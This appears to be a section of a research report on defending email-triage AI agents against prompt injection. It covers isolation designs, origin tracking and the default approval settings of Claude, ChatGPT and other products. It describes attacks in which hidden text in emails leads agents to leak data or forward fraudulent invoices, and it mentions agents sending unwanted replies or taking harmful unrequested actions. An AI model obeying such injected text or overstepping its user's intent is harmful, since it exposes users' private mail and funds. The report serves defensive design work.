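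A more serious problem is that the policy above also blocks legitimate work that nobody foresaw. The agent couldn't automatically answer a client who replies from a new address, or a colleague who asks the user to copy in a lawyer. But if the program saves the blocked reply as a draft, the user needs only half a minute to read and send it. Four such drafts a day would take two minutes, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on preventing the agent from writing to strangers.

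Blocking has a bigger downside when the task itself arrives by email, as with Alice's to-do list. The agent needs permissions to finish such a task that nobody could have listed beforehand, and an attacker could request the same ones in a hostile message. Asking the user to approve the extra permissions is better here than always blocking them or granting them automatically.

Users may also soon abandon a policy that blocks too much. Before the ConLeash study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of requests. Users who keep running into a narrow rule will probably replace it with a very broad one. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this in 1975, when they included ease of use among their principles of secure design so that people would routinely apply protections correctly.

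*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. The developer of a mail agent can do part of this before the agent sends anything. With the user's permission, the program can apply the proposed rules to the replies the user sent last month and count how many they would have blocked. The user would probably accept a reply rule that blocked one in twenty, but if it blocked half, the developer should change the rule before the user turns it off.

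## Separating the reading of mail from acting on it

A hostile email is dangerous because the model that reads it can also act. Narrow permissions limit the damage, but a triage agent still has to read strangers' mail and change the mailbox. A developer can divide this work between a component that reads untrusted content but has no tools and one that has the tools but never sees the content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the aim is to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action once a model has taken it in.

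### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test of whether an agent needs this separation. It names three properties: the agent processes untrusted input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent should have at most two of these within one session. If it needs all three, it should run only with human approval or another reliable check.

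A triage agent normally has all three. Meta's own example is an Email-Bot, and each way of removing one property affects triage differently.

| Property removed | Meta's version for email | Effect on a triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | Strangers' mail stays unsorted, and a friend's hijacked account still gets through |
| Private data | The agent runs in a test environment | It cannot work on a real mailbox |
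| Changes and communication | The agent sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Sorting continues, but replies to other people wait for the user |

Only the last option leaves a useful triage agent. Taken literally, it would also require approval for every label, because a label changes the mailbox. Meta's example restricts only sending, which is more sensible because asking about a label usually takes more time than the label saves. The rule does not distinguish the changes that matter from those that don't. It is more helpful when a developer applies it to each component separately. One component can then read the untrusted input while another has the private data and the tools, provided that almost nothing an attacker writes can pass between them.

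### Planning before reading

In the plan-then-execute design, the model plans its actions before the program fetches any untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then send an email to John's address, with the body still blank. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

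The plan can also be a short computer program, which allows more flexibility. If the user asks the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a vacation, the assistant does not know at first how many emails it will send. A program can find the collaborators and then email each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by working from a plan if its plans can be this flexible.

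They are less satisfied with the security, because hostile text can still supply the values that a fixed plan uses. Suppose the user says, "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting." The plan is to read the email, search the mailbox for the information, and send it to the sender. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email can make the agent search for something sensitive and send it to the attacker without departing from the plan.

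*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models, using the example of an assistant that updates a to-do list from a colleague's latest email. A privileged model plans and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code passes values between them. If the quarantined model finds an email address, the code stores it in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can specify that variable as the recipient of a message, and the code fills in the address when it makes the call.

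Beurer-Kellner and colleagues again expect little loss of usefulness. The planner is now safe from injection, but if the quarantined model, which is still vulnerable, drafts a reply, an attacker can influence the draft or hide private data in it. The developer should therefore give this model only the private mail that the draft requires.

### When the message decides the action

Both judgements of usefulness rest on a premise, which is that the choice of actions in an email assistant should very rarely depend on untrusted data. A definition by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, makes it possible to test this. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the mailbox and other data are in state *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

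⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible states *d*

A planner can choose the steps for sending John the schedule before anything reads the calendar, because looking up the schedule and sending it works whatever the calendar contains. It cannot do the same for "Sort my new mail and answer anything routine", because the right action depends on the message. The agent should archive a newsletter but answer a question from a conference organiser, so something has to read the message before the planner can choose what to do.

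The premise is more often true of direct commands. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, which cover office work, banking, travel and Slack. Only two of the 40 office tasks (5%) were data-dependent. The share was over 40% in banking and Slack, partly because users asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

An agent is also easier to attack when the content it reads determines what it does. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. Without a defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the content determined the action, 63.9% when the content supplied only details, such as an amount, and 43.3% when the user specified everything. Only four tasks let the content determine the action, but the rates for Gemini-2.5-Flash followed the same order. Most triage requests would also leave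 the action to the content.

### A reader that can return only a label

A triage agent can use a message's content to decide how to handle it without passing the text to the planner. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this method for an assistant that sorts files. The program starts a separate model for each file, which may return only a yes or no, or one of a few categories.

For email, the program would give each new message to a fresh reader that has no tools and no access to other mail. The reader must answer with one label from a list, such as "newsletter", "receipt", "personal", "needs a reply" or "unclear". Software can enforce this by restricting the model's output to those labels. Ordinary code then files the message by its label.

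Costa and colleagues justify this by how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among five labels carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. That is too little for an address or an instruction. Free text has no such limit, so their system can act on a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email while refusing to act on a summary of the same email.

A hostile message can then at worst get itself misfiled. An attacker also can't use an email to hide other mail, such as a bank's warning about a changed password, because the reader that labels the warning never sees the attacker's email. The attacker could influence that label only by writing part of the warning, for instance if it quotes a name that the attacker entered.

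The protection depends on which actions the labels trigger. If the label "invoice" made the program forward a message to accounts payable, the fraudulent invoice of October 2026 would not have needed a hidden instruction to get there, because "invoice" is the label an honest reader would give it. Labels should therefore trigger only actions that do little harm when the label is wrong. For a message labeled "needs a reply", the program could draft a reply but should not send it.

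A reader that sees only one message also lacks context. "Yes, that works" may be trivial or may accept a contract, depending on the thread. If the program supplies the whole thread, everyone who wrote in it can influence the label. It is safer to add a fact that code can check, such as whether the user has written to the sender before. Even with these measures, the reader can mislabel a message when no one is trying to manipulate it.

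### Tracking where each value came from

Labels are enough for sorting, but a reply needs text and a recipient, and either may come from untrusted mail. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by tracking where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a doubtful action.

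FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data a trust label and a set of permitted readers. For an email, the readers are its sender and recipients. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and its readers are those the two have in common:

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If a draft uses one email between the user and a conference organiser and another between the user and their manager, the set of people on both emails is {user, organiser} ∩ {user, manager} = {user}. The organiser is not in this set, so the draft contains something the organiser may not be entitled to see.

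FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables, as in Willison's design. Unlike CaMeL's planner, its planner may open a variable when it needs the contents to continue. The whole context then counts as untrusted, and later actions that require a trusted context fail the check.

The check can apply two tests to outgoing mail. A message passes the first if trusted data alone led to the decision to send it and to the choice of recipient. It passes the second if every recipient is already allowed to read the content. In later work on FIDES, a message can be sent if it passes either test. A stricter developer could require both, and also require the text itself to come from trusted sources.

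### One reply and one forwarded contract

Suppose the organiser emails to ask whether the user will still speak on Thursday, and a standing rule lets the agent confirm appointments in the user's calendar. The program stores the body of the email in a variable marked as untrusted. An isolated reader returns the label "asks to confirm an appointment". Code then looks for a matching calendar entry that the user has accepted and that lists the organiser as a participant.

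The program fills a template with the date and sends it to the address in the calendar entry. The user's rule and the accepted entry determined the recipient and the text, and the organiser already knows the date. The reply therefore passes even the strict check and goes out without an approval request. The program should not use the entry's description, because an attacker can put text there by sending a calendar invitation.

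If the organiser also asks for a summary of the talk, the template is not enough. A quarantined model could draft the summary from the user's correspondence with their manager, but the draft would be untrusted and the organiser is not among its permitted readers, so under the strict check the program must ask the user.

Forwarding a contract from Maria, a business partner, to the user's lawyer gives different results depending on how the request arose.

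| What happened | Where the lawyer's address came from | Strict check | FIDES with either test sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to forward the contract | The user's address book | Ask | Send |
| The user asked, but Maria's email gives a new address for the lawyer | Maria's email | Ask | Ask |
| An email claiming to be from the lawyer asks for the contract | That email | Ask | Ask |

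In the first case, the strict check requires the user's confirmation because the contract came from outside and the lawyer is not yet one of its readers. Confirmation adds little here, since the user has just chosen both the document and the recipient. In the other two cases, it is useful because a stranger may have chosen where the contract goes. The approval card could show that the address came from an email and not from the address book.

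Origin tracking does not establish whether content is genuine. If a standing rule tells the agent to forward invoices to accounts payable, the recipient is trusted but every invoice is untrusted. A strict check then requires the user to confirm every invoice, while a looser check lets the agent forward fraudulent invoices along with genuine ones.

### Results on AgentDojo

*SecOPD* (2026) reports that one recent version of AgentDojo has 949 pairs of user tasks and attacks, 560 of which involve office work. The benchmark counts how many attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes.

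Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. Keeping untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21, and checking origins before each call reduced it to zero. The checks also stopped legitimate work, so the agent completed fewer tasks when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with origin checks | FIDES with origin checks |
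|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

For office tasks, keeping text in variables recovered more than half of the performance lost to the checks. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The zero needs two qualifications. First, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every field where hostile text appeared. The developer of a mail agent must decide which fields to trust without that information, and can easily get one wrong. For example, a developer might trust the user's sent folder, even though replies often quote the message they answer. Second, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers reclassified.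 One of their reasons for such changes was that the policy allowed some Slack messages to colleagues even after the agent had read untrusted text. In email, allowing such messages could let an attacker impersonate the user to colleagues.

Reports on CaMeL agree about its security but differ on its usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that agents with CaMeL perform tasks comparably to agents without it. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

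The set-up may explain part of this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that CaMeL's planner must write code to process a tool's result before it has seen one, so it needs an exact description of the result's format. AgentDojo does not supply these descriptions, and CaMeL needed them added to perform reasonably well. A mail agent has so few tools that its developer could write all the descriptions in advance.

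In a harder test, Ma and colleagues automatically adapted the attacks to each of ten defences. CaMeL was still the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of five models. They did not test the office tasks. Their own system, ROPE, checks the origin of only sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. A mail agent that tracks only recipients and attachments may therefore keep much of the protection with a smaller loss of task completion.

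### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo rarely tests the situation that triage creates, where the agent must plan during the run. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Costa and colleagues' broader classification implies about 20. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same gap in agent benchmarks generally.

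AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, many of which involve email. In each, the agent has to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models, and no attack succeeded. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%.

This result probably understates how well CaMeL would work in a mailbox. The researchers told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so a blocked task could not continue. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because, they note, it needs extensive policies written for each setting. Still, a design that follows only its first plan cannot do work that depends on later instructions. It needs either a fixed set of labels or a person to decide which instructions to accept.

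### How many questions remain

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier tests for scoring agents with origin checks as if nobody could approve a blocked action, while letting unprotected agents act freely. In practice, an unprotected agent would have to ask before each consequential action. The researchers therefore counted the approval requests that each design, running on GPT-5, would need to complete AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was present.

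| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without asking | Approval requests in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent, asking only when an origin check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner what the policy requires and making it explain why it needs to open a variable before opening it. With GPT-5, it asked the user for confirmation about once in every 11 completed tasks, compared with about three times in every four for the agent that always asked. The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed somewhat more tasks than FIDES but made 23.8 confirmation requests, compared with 7.8 for FIDES.

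Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an email as trustworthy. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement lets the agent complete them all, whereas FIDES might need ten approvals. This suits Alice's list, but the user vouches for everything in the email, including text they may not have seen. An endorsement request should therefore show the complete text. For an email from a stranger, ten separate approvals are probably safer.

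These counts assume that users approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, which real users do not. But users should judge requests better when they receive fewer of them. If one request in 1,000 is hostile and origin tracking removes six of every seven harmless ones, about one in 140 of the remaining requests is hostile. People seem to catch more unsafe requests when such requests are more common, though no one has tested this with origin tracking.

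*Flowsh* (November 2026) describes a system that tracks origins for an agent that runs shell commands. During attacks, it made an average of 1.2 approval requests before a refusal stopped the attack, compared with 3.5 and 4.1 for two common kinds of restricted environment. It completed 88.2% of a set of knowledge tasks when it could get approval and 58.8% when every request was denied. The lower figure suggests how much an agent can complete when nobody answers its requests. An agent that sorts mail overnight would face the same problem, although it could leave the blocked actions for the morning.

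### What separation does not prevent

An attacker can still alter the text of a reply that a quarantined model drafts. Origin tracking can limit who receives the reply. Under the looser check, however, a false promise or a misleading request can still be sent if the user approved the action and the recipient. Requiring trusted text prevents this, but in practice it limits automatic replies to templates.

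False summaries also remain possible, because the quarantined model has to read the message it summarises. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. Meta says that its rule does not cover false information in an agent's answers. The damage is limited if each model reads a single message in isolation and ordinary code lists the summaries. A hostile email could then falsify its own summary without affecting the summary of a bank's warning below it.

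An agent's choices can leak some information even when it sends no private text. FIDES tracks the data in a message but not what a recipient can infer from the fact that the agent sent it. If an agent automatically confirms appointments but doesn't reply when the calendar has no matching entry, an outsider could ask about one date after another and learn when the user is busy. Requiring the sender to be listed in the calendar entry, as in the organiser example, prevents this leak.

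Separation also does little to prevent overreach when there is no attacker. A planner that has never read hostile text can still misunderstand the user and send an unwanted reply. Kolluri and colleagues say that origin checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on the model's own errors. An origin check would have stopped some of the unwanted replies in the test with 4,200 pairs of work emails, because the model had read the email before it decided to reply. It would not stop a mistaken reply based entirely on trusted data, such as a confirmation of the wrong meeting.

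Requests for something new are the hardest to fit into a fixed structure. If a client writes that the delivery address has changed and asks the agent to update the order, tell the courier and reissue the invoice, no label in a short list describes the task, and all its details come from the client. The agent can prepare the three changes, but the user has to decide whether to believe the email.

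## What current email agents ask about by default

By late 2026, whether an email agent asks before sending a message depends as much on the user's plan and settings as on the product. Anthropic is moving most paying Claude users to a mode in which a reviewer model, instead of the user, checks each action. ChatGPT runs actions it rates as low-risk without asking and may ask about others, while most small mail applications never ask.

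### Defaults for each kind of action

The table shows what happens if neither the user nor an administrator has changed the settings. The Claude columns describe Claude's Gmail connector, which links it to a Gmail account. The OpenClaw column gives the default from May 2026 for an agent that handles mail by running commands on the user's computer, as Yue's did.

| Action | Claude, manual mode | Claude, Auto mode | ChatGPT | OpenClaw |
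|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Not clearly stated | Runs | Probably runs | Runs |
| Label | Asks | Runs unless flagged | Not stated | Runs |
| Draft | Asks | Runs unless flagged | Not stated | Runs |
| Send, reply, forward | Asks | Runs unless flagged | May ask or refuse | Runs |
| Delete | Asks before moving mail to trash; cannot delete permanently | Moves mail to trash unless flagged; cannot delete permanently | May ask or refuse | Runs |
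| Create a filter or rule | Asks | Runs unless flagged | Not stated; may ask or refuse if it counts as a change to settings | Runs |
| Who can change the default? | The user; an organisation's owner can require approval or block a tool | The same | The user or a workspace administrator | The user |

Some of the "asks" entries for Claude depend on a general statement. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* specifically says that sending, replying and forwarding need the user's approval. It also says that outside Auto mode, every action Claude takes for the user needs approval. That should cover labels, drafts and filters, but the article does not mention them individually or say whether reading counts as an action.

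The connector's directory page, Anthropic's *Gmail*, lists 24 tools. One creates filters, but none deletes mail permanently.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent, however. One setup guide says the same connector can only read and search mail, so users should check which tools their own account offers.

### How Claude's default changed

Claude became able to send Gmail messages in August 2026. Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that it asked for approval by default, but users could let it send without asking. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* also described asking as the default. The current version adds the qualifier "outside Auto mode".

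That exception now covers many users. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. According to the help article, Claude asks by default outside Auto mode, but new sessions on these plans will usually start in Auto mode.

Anthropic's reasons come from coding. It took its users' high approval rate as a sign that many were clicking without reading, and it wanted agents to work for longer without interruption. Among business customers, people who used auto mode in Claude Code shipped about 25% more code changes. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

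The second comparison is suggestive, but users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each. Neither result shows how well the reviewer judges email, although Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products.

Anthropic's Gmail article warns that the automatic check can miss risky actions and explains how to restore approval. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser extension that can also operate webmail, advises people to watch Claude closely or consider manual approval for "messages sent as you". This is more supervision than Anthropic's new default provides for sending mail.

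Between the two versions of the Gmail article, Claude also became able to open attachments of up to about 12 MB. This makes it more useful for invoices and contracts but gives attackers another place to put instructions.

### Different rules in the browser

Claude follows two sets of rules for the same mailbox if a user connects it to Gmail and also lets it use webmail in Chrome. According to the Chrome guide, Claude may not permanently delete emails or carry out instructions it finds in them, in any mode. The second prohibition would rule out a legitimate request to complete the to-do list in Alice's email. The guide does not specify whether code enforces these prohibitions or whether they depend on the model's training, in which case a hostile message could still get around them.

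In Claude's older Chrome side panel, manual mode shows a plan that lists the websites Claude will use and its approach to the task. The newer panel shows no plan and starts in Auto mode. If the user switches to manual mode, Claude asks before each action and offers an "Allow all for this website" button.

Losing the plan could matter, because users of Claude Code rejected plans far more often than individual requests. The new button also gives Claude very broad permission on a mail site. According to the guide, Claude still asks on an always-allowed site before it downloads files, enters sensitive information or grants authorisations. Sending a message is not on that list, so one click could apparently let Claude send every later email without asking.

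### How ChatGPT decides

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

- "Always ask" covers both reading and changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read without asking, but not make changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also approves changes that ChatGPT rates as low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" removes the approval requests for supported actions.

The third applies unless another setting overrides it, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. The fourth cannot be the default for a whole account, although a user may be able to choose it for one app.

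OpenAI says an action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its first example is sending an email. These criteria are sensible and close to those that decide whether undo can replace approval. But OpenAI does not promise to ask before every email. It says only that higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied", and it does not say how it rates the risk of adding a label or writing a draft.

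ChatGPT has asked at least some users before sending an email. The reporter in TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* clicked "Details" to see the exact message, then "Allow". Showing the exact message is better than only describing it, but a user in a hurry can apparently click "Allow" without opening the details.

Some ChatGPT approval requests include an "Always allow" button, which acts as a standing rule. OpenAI does not offer it to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. A narrower option approves the current action and all future low-risk actions on that account. A user who clicks it to approve one email may not know which other actions ChatGPT classifies as low-risk.

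ChatGPT can also work as a full triage agent, because eligible users can create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews the action, so a reply to an overnight message could wait until morning.

OpenAI is stricter about money. When ChatGPT proposes an asset trade, the user must confirm each transaction in a window that the financial provider controls, even if they have saved a permission. This resembles the trusted approval card in Kodathala and colleagues' system, since in both cases the agent does not control what the user sees. OpenAI's articles describe no equivalent rule for email, although a fraudulent message from the user's address can also cause large losses.

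The names of the settings have also changed. An apparently earlier version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". Under "Important actions", ChatGPT asked before actions that could have a meaningful effect outside it. Under the newer "low-risk" setting, ChatGPT has more room to refuse an action instead of asking. These differences do not establish that the default itself changed, and OpenAI gives no reason for the new names.

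### What administrators decide

People who use an agent at work may have little say over its defaults. The current version of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business. Enterprise and education workspaces start with a selected set enabled, and new apps are generally off until an administrator enables them. Administrators can also decide when ChatGPT asks for confirmation. Employees who build custom agents for colleagues set those agents' approval rules, within the workspace's policies.

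Outlook requires more steps than Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, a Microsoft administrator may have to approve the permissions, and a ChatGPT administrator must separately enable the actions. Anthropic's *Release notes* list tools added to Claude's Microsoft 365 connector in July 2026 to draft, send and organise mail and change mailbox settings. Members can also use these only after a Microsoft administrator and a Claude administrator have both agreed.

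Requiring an administrator's approval gives an organisation time to consider the risk, but the administrator can still approve too much. ChatGPT's list of Outlook permissions includes MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, which would let a program create a forwarding rule. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT needs to read mailbox settings to find the user's time zone and categories, but not why it needs to change those settings. Before approving the list, an administrator can turn off optional permissions and disable actions that require permissions the organisation does not want to grant.

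Claude gives organisations more detailed controls. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, an owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members cannot override the choice. A company could let Claude search and label Gmail freely, require approval for replies, and block forwarding and filters. It should also restrict the tool that removes labels, because an agent could use it to archive mail.

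In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, members cannot permanently approve tools that make changes unless an owner allows it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Members can use Auto mode unless an owner forbids it, but most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval. An employee of a large company may therefore see approval requests that a customer on a personal plan does not.

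### Gemini, Copilot and a stricter alternative

Gemini's email features depend on the version. When a TechRadar reporter asked the Gemini chatbot to send an email, it replied that it could not, though chatbots can be wrong about their own abilities. The Gmail connector for Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for businesses, can send mail. Google Cloud also lists tools that change labels and create or delete filters. The list alone does not show which tools run without approval, so a company should check before connecting a mailbox.

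Microsoft introduced Copilot in Outlook in 2023 to summarise threads and draft replies for the user to send. What Copilot does without asking may have changed by late 2026.

The Work agent from Mistral, a French AI company, has a stricter default. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service. This rule is easier to understand than a risk rating, but an agent that triages email would have to ask before applying each label.

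### Why two surveys disagree

Wu and colleagues found that 57 of the 63 email applications they studied ran fully automatically. The other six required approval for sensitive operations, but the researchers' attack succeeded at least once against every application.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (April 2026), Wang, Li and Tian counted how many of 21 deployed agent systems offered each of five kinds of protection, and how many research papers studied each kind.

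| Protection | Systems, out of 21 | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Configurable boundaries, such as permitted folders | 16 | 4 |
| Approval at runtime | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels on data | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks against the user's intent | 0 | 5 |

The difference comes mainly from the choice of products. Wu and colleagues studied mail applications found mostly through code-sharing sites, many of them small projects. The systems that Wang, Li and Tian name are mostly large coding or general-purpose agents, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Manus, whose makers have security staff and customers who demand controls. A coding agent can also wipe a disk with one command, so developers have long had an obvious reason to build an approval step.

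The surveys also measure different things. Wang, Li and Tian counted a system as having a given kind of mechanism if it included at least one, whether or not people used it. Wu and colleagues classified applications by whether they acted automatically. OpenClaw's approval step is off by default, so it would count as having approval in Wang, Li and Tian's survey and probably as automatic in Wu and colleagues'.

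Neither figure describes Claude or ChatGPT, the assistants most people are likely to connect to their mail. Both assistants have approval features, like most systems in the survey of larger products, but Claude in Auto mode behaves more like the 57 automatic applications, except that it adds a reviewer.

The two zeros might leave out agents that automatically treat all outside mail as untrusted, because such agents would not need the user to label anything. Wang, Li and Tian counted trust labels only as a feature that users can see, and they think users find these labels hard to understand.

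The finding that none of the 21 systems checked intent was doubtful even in April. Claude Code was one of the systems, and Anthropic had described its auto mode in March. Anthropic says this mode checks whether actions match what the user intended. Wang, Li and Tian may have left it out because they define an intent check as checking every action against the user's request, and auto mode lets some actions through without review.

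They treat companies' shared preference for human control as a natural experiment, arguing that companies learned from experience that human control works better than automation. But companies also choose protections because they are cheap to build, familiar to customers or easy to explain. Six months later, Anthropic announced that most of its apps would stop asking for approval by default, saying that in its experience users approved nearly everything.
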